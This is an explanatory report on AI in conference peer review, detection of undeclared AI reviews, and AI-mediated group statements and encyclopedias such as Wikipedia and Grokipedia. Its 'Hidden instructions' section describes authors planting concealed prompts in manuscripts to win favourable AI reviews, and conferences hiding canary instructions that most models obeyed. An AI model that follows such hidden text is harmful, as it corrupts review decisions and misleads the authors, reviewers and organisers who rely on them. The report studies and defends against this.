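Reviewers seldom repeat the experiments or inspect the raw data, and they may not read everything. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, expects them to read the body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, which often contain the full proofs. Reviewers also disagree. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, two committees reached different decisions on about 25% of the papers they both reviewed.

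An AI can advise a human reviewer, write a labelled review that appears beside the human ones, or replace the reviewer. The AI conferences discussed below all forbid replacing the reviewer, but some reviewers submit AI-written reviews as their own.

### Advice to reviewers at ICLR 2025

The strongest evidence on AI advice to reviewers comes from a randomized trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

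Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs saw the advice, and the reviewer could ignore it. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for advice.

Of the 18,946 reviews that received advice, 26.6% changed afterwards, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out 3,521 eligible reviews that got no advice, most of which didn't need any. Even if none of those changed, 22.4% of all eligible reviews did, so the advice led to at least 13 extra revisions per 100 eligible reviews.

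In a blind comparison of 100 revised reviews with their originals, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result shows that taking the advice improves a review but does not measure how much the average review improved. Reviews eligible for suggestions grew by only 14 words more than the others.

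The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups had roughly 7,700 and 3,900 papers, so the trial could have missed a rise in the acceptance rate of up to about 3 percentage points.

The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors in the papers. The system's designers had told it not to suggest new criticisms. The system also rarely corrected reviewers' misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

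Other organisers are now testing similar tools. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a 2026 pilot of a tool that flags weak points in reviews of language research. NeurIPS is randomly assigning consenting reviewers to work alone, with an AI model they can question freely, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them.

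### A labelled AI review at AAAI-26

AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in its main track. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers.

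In a survey, authors and committee members rated statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67) and raising new points (by 0.61). They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22).

Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

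The survey probably overstates the AI's lead. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews, and they favoured the AI more than committee members did. An author may also resent a human reviewer for giving the paper a low score, which the AI could not do. The survey was voluntary, and the 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

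Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group. It therefore cannot show whether the AI reviews changed which papers AAAI accepted, or whether they improved its decisions.

### Planting errors in papers

A more direct test is to put a known error in a paper and see whether a review mentions it. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to make 783 altered versions, each with one deliberate flaw, of papers that AAAI had accepted the year before. They compared reviews from the full AAAI system with reviews produced by a single request to a model. They used another model to judge whether each review identified the flaw.

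| Kind of flaw | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem and argument) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system clearly did better, but it still missed about a quarter of the flaws in correctness. It also left out some flaws it had found. The stage that examined significance caught 53% of the flaws in significance, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

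The test did not count false alarms, so a review that listed every conceivable objection would score well. Many survey comments were complaints that the AI reviews were too long and picky. Flaws that a language model generates may also be easier for another model to detect than scientists' real mistakes. No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the test cannot show whether the AI finds more errors than people do. To find out, researchers would have to give the AI and human reviewers the same altered papers, along with some unaltered ones to measure false alarms.

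### Undeclared AI reviews

Some reviewers have a chatbot write their reviews without saying so. In an early study, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI text, examined the reviews for ICLR 2026. It concluded that 21% were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed signs of AI use, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

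Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram's detector and four others. They took reviews from 2017 and earlier, when no reviewer could have used ChatGPT, and had language models polish them or write new ones for the same papers. Pangram's detector caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones. But it labelled 3.1% of the polished human reviews as AI-written, and many conferences allow polishing. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations.

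Polishing alone cannot explain the 21% figure. Even if all the other ICLR reviewers had used AI to polish their own drafts, the detector's error rates in this test imply that AI wrote about 19% of the reviews. However, the 21% may include reviews that a model expanded from the reviewer's own main points, since Saha and colleagues found that detectors can label such mixed reviews as fully AI-generated.

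ICLR (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The chairs treated a flag as one possible sign of a poor review, not as proof of misconduct.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers checked for reviews written by AI. They hid an instruction in each paper that told any AI model writing a review to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer who wrote without AI would almost never use both.

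The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trap mainly caught people who gave the file to a model and copied its answer. The 1% is also a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI for some tasks, so the share among reviewers who had agreed not to use it must have been higher.

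### Many reviews from a few models

A paper with four reviewers should get four independent readings. If AI wrote 21% of reviews and these were distributed at random, about one such paper in five would have at least two AI-written reviews. An area chair who saw the same objection in both might take it as confirmation, but AI models often make the same errors. They may also miss the same flaws, so a second review from the AAAI system might catch few of the planted errors the first missed.

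A single AI review is much less of a problem and may add variety. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises another study by Liang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with human reviewers' points by 31% for Nature journals and 39% for ICLR. Two human reviewers overlapped by a similar amount. One AI review may therefore add about as many new points as another human review would, but a second from the same model would probably add far fewer.

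When one system reviews every paper, its weaknesses affect the whole conference. People reported that the AI reviewer at AAAI judged novelty poorly, which could have affected thousands of papers in the same way, whereas a human reviewer with that weakness affects only a few. Some survey respondents also worried that authors would start tailoring their papers to the AI reviewer. For its 2027 conference, AAAI will show reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own, so that it can't influence their first judgements.

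### Hidden instructions

In 2025, researchers found manuscripts containing hidden instructions that asked AI reviewers for a favourable review. The authors typically used white or microscopic text, which people overlook but software can read. A language model can process such text as if it were a request from its user. Hiding these instructions is a form of judge hacking, since it makes the review more favourable without improving the paper.

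The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a social media post and a research paper from late 2024, both meant to expose the weakness. Some authors later used it in retaliation. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) includes an account from one of them, who blamed a rejection on an AI-written review.

ICLR treats a hidden instruction as collusion if it leads to a positive AI-written review. AAAI can respond to attacks on its review system by rejecting papers or banning authors for several years.

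Conference organisers now also hide instructions in papers to catch reviewers who use AI, which can confuse honest reviewers. NeurIPS did this with its 2026 submissions, as ICML had done. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw the text after converting a file, assumed that the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection when he found the same text in another paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise authors for it.

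ICML's organisers tested the hidden instruction before setting their trap, and most of the models they tried followed it more than 80% of the time. Models might be more likely to resist an instruction to praise a bad paper than one to include a harmless phrase, but a conference that lets AI review its papers still cannot assume that models will ignore hidden text.

### Current rules

Conferences differ on how much AI help reviewers may use. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* contains the rules for 2027.

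| Conference | Permitted use of AI | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2027 | The organisers add one labelled AI review without scores, and AI summaries of reviewers' discussions | People make all decisions |
| ICLR 2027 | Reviewers may get limited help with writing | They must disclose it and submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model |
| ICML 2026 | None for some reviewers; others may use AI to understand the paper and polish their review | Authors can insist on reviewers who use no AI |
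| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers may do background research with chatbots but may not upload papers to them | Hidden instructions in the papers |

*Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum information conference QIP, lets reviewers use AI assistance if they disclose it, but they must still read and judge the paper themselves.

Saha and colleagues conclude that no conference can enforce a rule that allows reviewers to polish their reviews with AI but forbids every other use, because detectors cannot reliably tell a polished review from a generated one. ICLR's new rule gives organisers an original text to compare with the final review. A reviewer could still have a model write the "original". ICLR forbids this, but violations may be hard to prove.

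### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

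At two weeks per manuscript, one referee would need about 28 years to check them all. Experts can take months or years to check a single major result. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about one of the best-known results, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. This is little evidence that the result is wrong, because a weaker model may reject a correct proof that it cannot follow.

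Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within days, all from the group without machine-checked proofs. This small share is weak evidence about the error rate because experts have had so little time to check the manuscripts.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, which greatly reduces the work of checking them. In Lean, an author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier steps. If the program accepts the proof and has no bugs, the formal statement is proved, and nobody has to search a long or confusing argument for gaps.

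People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, a famous open question is whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version would say that for every number *n* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. If someone wrote "or" instead of "and", the statement would be easy to prove, because Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would not answer the question about twin primes. In real research, such a mistake could be hidden in a definition that the statement relies on.

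Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The owner of the website that lists the problems had marked them "open" because he did not know of a solution.

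With a machine-checked proof, a referee can focus on the statement, its definitions and the earlier literature. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn why something is true, and a proof that passes Lean's checks may not help them much with that. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

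Formal checking can do much less outside mathematics. Lean could verify the arithmetic in the Zelnorm analysis, but not whether a patient had a heart attack.

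## AI in collective writing: group statements and Wikipedia

Most Wikipedia edits appear immediately, without the prior review that most scientific papers receive, and anyone can correct errors afterwards. This is typical of collective revision, in which every member of a group can change a shared text. AI can either write the text for people to criticise or criticise what people write. In the best-known experiments, an AI did the writing, which Wikipedia's volunteers have largely forbidden on the site.

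### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. A group of about five people takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and goes through these steps:

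1. Each member privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting formula picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several statements.
4. The members rank these statements, and the same formula picks the group's choice.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
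6. The system writes revised statements that take the critiques into account. The members rank those, then choose between the best revised statement and the earlier winner.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The members never talk to each other, and they can't edit the statement themselves.

The second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, scores each draft for each member. As with Elo ratings, the gap between two drafts' scores gives the chance that the member prefers the higher-scoring one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance.

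The voting formula compares drafts in pairs, which stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members favour raising a tax, and the system offers three nearly identical drafts in favour and one against. If members could vote only for their favourite, the three supporters might each pick a different draft, and the opposing draft would win with two votes. In pairwise comparisons, each supporting draft beats the opposing one three to two.

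### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part. The main comparisons were as follows.

| Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's statement or a human mediator's | 439 | Group members preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement or the earlier winner | 1,692 | Members preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revision with or without the critiques | 245 | Members ranked statements that used the critiques higher |
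| Agreement before and after AI mediation | 1,692 | Rose by about 8 points |
| Agreement before and after reading each other's opinions | 372 | No change |

The comparison with human mediators used first drafts because that experiment had no critique phase. The human mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so professionals might have done better. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but group members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

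The agreement score is the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of the question. In a group of five, a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60, so one person changing sides can raise the score by 40 points. An average rise of 8 points is therefore equal to one person joining the majority in every five discussions.

The comparison group read each other's opinions without discussing them, so the experiment can't show that an AI mediator works better than a conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when a human mediator had written the preferred statement, so the procedure may matter more than whether an AI runs it.

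Tessler and colleagues measured minority influence with software that places a text on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average. The first statement lay 29% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's, and the revised statement 36% of the way, so the critiques gave the minority a little more than its proportional weight. Members' own views tended to shift toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The measure covers only a statement's overall position, so it can't show whether a particular objection survived.

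A representative sample of 200 people later used the system in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change.

### Why agreement does not make a statement true

Every step of the procedure favors statements that the group approves of. Suppose five people discuss whether regulators were right to stop sales of Zelnorm. Four believe the drug caused many strokes, and the fifth has read the trial counts. A statement that repeats the belief would probably beat a more careful one by four votes to one. The fifth member's critique might improve the next draft. But if nobody had read the counts, the procedure would not supply them, and all five could endorse a false sentence.

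Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does no fact-checking and can turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise describes it as a tool for participants who are already informed. An ordinary citizens' assembly hears from experts before it deliberates, but the virtual assembly skipped this stage.

Many of the questions, such as what the voting age should be, have no factual answer. A group may still need an agreed position to act, and the system offers one.

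### Disputes over agreement as a goal

Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement even on questions of value. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. In a later paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine's developers suggest that common ground can include a clear account of what a group disagrees about, which could prepare the group for a vote or a negotiation. That would answer part of the objection, but a system that selects statements for endorsement will produce such an account only if members prefer it to a vaguer statement of unity.

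Participants may also have trusted the statements because a machine wrote them. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may see the system as objective because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. Researchers could test this by showing groups the same statements and telling half the groups that a person wrote them.

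Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the experiments cannot distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who accepted a well-chosen wording. He proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science. Participants rate a set of arguments and rank several policies, before and after they deliberate. For each pair of people, one correlation measures how similar their ratings are and another how similar their rankings are. The index is

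1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations, ignoring sign).

Suppose two people's ratings of the arguments correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings at only 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so the index for this pair is 0. If the rankings correlate at 0.7 after a discussion, the index rises to 0.8. People who still disagree can score highly if they differ about the policies as much as about the arguments. In 12 human citizens' assemblies, the index rose by about 0.1 on average.

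The index would help show whether a mediator had changed how people reason or only found wording they accept. It would not measure truth, because a group can reason consistently from a false premise. Flechtner's experiments used groups made up entirely of AI models, which gained only about 0.03 on the index and began with a third of the diversity found in human assemblies. The results are evidence against using models to replace absent citizens, but the experiments did not test a mediator working with real citizens.

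Other experiments in 2026 gave AI a smaller role. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people thought an issue through with an AI before they talked to each other. Their groups converged more than other groups, with no sign that the AI had pushed opinions in a particular direction. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had groups of three allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 whether groups had no AI facilitator or either of two kinds, and people felt about equally heard.

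### How Wikipedia corrects errors

Wikipedia's rules make errors relatively easy to find and remove. Articles must use reliable sources that readers can check, and editors may not add their own research. The site keeps earlier versions of each page, so an editor can undo a bad change in seconds. Editors discuss disputes on the article's talk page, as in the Zelnorm example. They also maintain a list of frequently discussed sources, so they don't have to debate the same newspaper's reliability on every page. This system doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a given article, so an error in a little-read one can survive for a long time.

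Wikipedia's system worked partly because writing a paragraph with sources usually took longer than checking one. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. A chatbot can write such a paragraph in seconds, but a careful checker still has to open every source.

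### The rules on AI text in late 2026

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Editors may nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion |
| 24 November 2025 | A guideline tells editors not to generate new articles from scratch |
| 20 March 2026 | A stronger guideline bans generating or rewriting any article content |
| 16 September 2026 | An automatic filter starts looking for citations that may come from AI tools |
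| 24 September 2026 | Editors see a warning when they paste text that carries traces of a major chatbot |

Wikipedia's November guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), covered only new articles. Many editors had regarded it as a placeholder, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* reports that editors approved the guideline's replacement by 40 votes to 2.

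The March guideline has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, by the training organisation Wiki Education, AI-written comments are not allowed on talk pages either, so people still have to make their own arguments about an article. German-language Wikipedia adopted a wider ban with the support of almost two thirds of participants, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

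Enforcement is difficult because some people write like chatbots. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models therefore requires more evidence than stylistic signs before anyone punishes an editor, and recommends checking whether the text meets the site's content policies. Conferences that try to police AI-written reviews face a similar problem, but Wikipedia's editors can remove a paragraph for having bad sources without proving who or what wrote it.

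### Cleaning up

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair poor AI text. Articles with fluent prose and normal-looking references take much longer to deal with than easy cases, such as an article that still contains a chatbot's reply to its user. During the debate over speedy deletion, one reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor as saying that reports about AI were overwhelming volunteers before the March ban.

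Editors have also resisted AI text from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. In June 2025 the foundation began testing AI-generated summaries of articles. Many editors objected that invented facts would damage readers' trust, and the foundation halted the rollout that month.

Estimates of how much AI text Wikipedia contains are incomplete. Princeton researchers examined about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 and concluded that AI had helped write about 5% of them. Some were on harmless subjects, while others promoted businesses or political interests. The estimate predates the ban and excludes text added to existing articles.

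Wiki Education has spot-checked the work of new editors in its programmes since ChatGPT appeared, mainly to see whether their citations were real. It warns that AI text often fails verification, meaning that the cited source doesn't support the sentence. A reviewer who only confirms that the source exists will miss this error. Volunteers on X made the same mistake with many health notes, most of which were a few sentences long.

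### An encyclopedia that AI writes and reviews

AI does nearly all the work on Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. The model Grok writes some articles and adapts others from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects, and Grok also proposes its own changes. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that AI suggestions overtook human ones in December 2025 and made up more than three quarters of proposed changes.

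The main advantage is speed. Grokipedia began with more than 800,000 articles and had over 5.6 million by early 2026, compared with about 7 million on English Wikipedia. But the two sites use different sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted almost 600,000 citations by type, and *What did Elon change?* (2025) checked citations against the Wikipedia editors' list of sources.

| Share of citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
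|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic work | 27% | About 10% |
| Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Sources they have blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

The difference is larger among articles that Grokipedia did not adapt from Wikipedia under its open licence. Of these, 11.7% cite at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Length may explain part of this gap, because Grokipedia's articles tend to be longer and so have more chances to cite one.

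These figures measure sourcing, not accuracy. The last three rows also apply Wikipedia's standards to Grokipedia, and most citations on both sites fall outside those three categories. The share of academic sources is a less partisan measure, and Wikipedia's is 2.7 times Grokipedia's. Both studies used the 2025 version of Grokipedia, which has since had a major rewrite.

Most of the direct evidence on accuracy is reports of individual errors. In November 2025 the fact-checking site PolitiFact examined Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist, which copied Wikipedia's and added one line saying that her father had died in May 2021. The source cited for that line was a 2017 article. Such cases show that Grok's own review misses obvious mistakes, but not how often.

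A reader who noticed that date could have removed the sentence on Wikipedia, but on Grokipedia the reader has to get the change approved by the same model that approved the sentence. If Grok misreads a source when writing, it may well misread it again when checking, just as copies of a model tend to share errors in agent discussion. Readers also can't correct errors themselves when the system stops. Grokipedia stopped processing their suggestions in March 2026 and Grok's own edits ended in late April, so errors stayed in place until updates resumed in September.

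A community also brings in people with their own reasons to care about a page. The subject of an article, a local historian or a political opponent may notice something that a general-purpose model would not look for. They can be biased, but in different directions, and their arguments stay on the talk page for later editors to read.

### What human approval costs

Having AI propose changes for people to approve saves less time than one might expect, because most of the effort is often in reading. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion evolves.

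Replacing a human mediator with an AI such as the Habermas Machine saves little of the total time a group spends on a statement. If five people each spend 15 minutes on a round and a human mediator would take five minutes to write the statement, the AI saves about 6% of the 80 minutes. The share is even smaller for larger groups.

For an encyclopedia, the cost depends on how many proposals are good. Let *t* be the minutes a volunteer needs to check a proposal properly and *g* the share of proposals worth accepting. The time spent on each accepted edit is then

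*t* / *g*.

Suppose a volunteer needs 10 minutes to check an edit proposed by AI and 30 minutes to write the same edit. AI proposals save time only if more than a third of them are good. If a fifth are good, volunteers spend an average of 50 minutes checking for each edit they accept. A volunteer who skims each proposal for two minutes will finish faster but will also miss errors, leaving them for someone else to find later. These times are invented, and Wikipedia would have to measure its own to tell whether such a scheme was worthwhile.

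Filtering proposals before people see them would raise *g*. X's largest AI writer does this by discarding most of its drafts, which the platform's quotas encourage. Wikipedia could let an AI account propose a few edits a day and raise the limit only if editors kept accepting them. Careful reviewers would need to check a random sample of the edits, because otherwise an account could earn a higher limit with edits that merely look right. Human involvement can take up a lot of attention and still produce few published notes, as with X's collaborative notes, which an AI revises in response to volunteers' suggestions.

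Choosing tasks that are quick to check would lower *t*. An editor can see within seconds whether two articles give different birth dates for the same person, but may need an hour to verify a new section on that person's career. In 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested uses of the quicker kind, such as having AI point out inconsistencies and missing information. People would still write the text, and AI would critique it. The same formula applies to these critiques. If only one alert in 20 is right and each takes a minute to check, finding a real error takes 20 minutes on average, which may be worthwhile for a false birth date but not for a missing comma.
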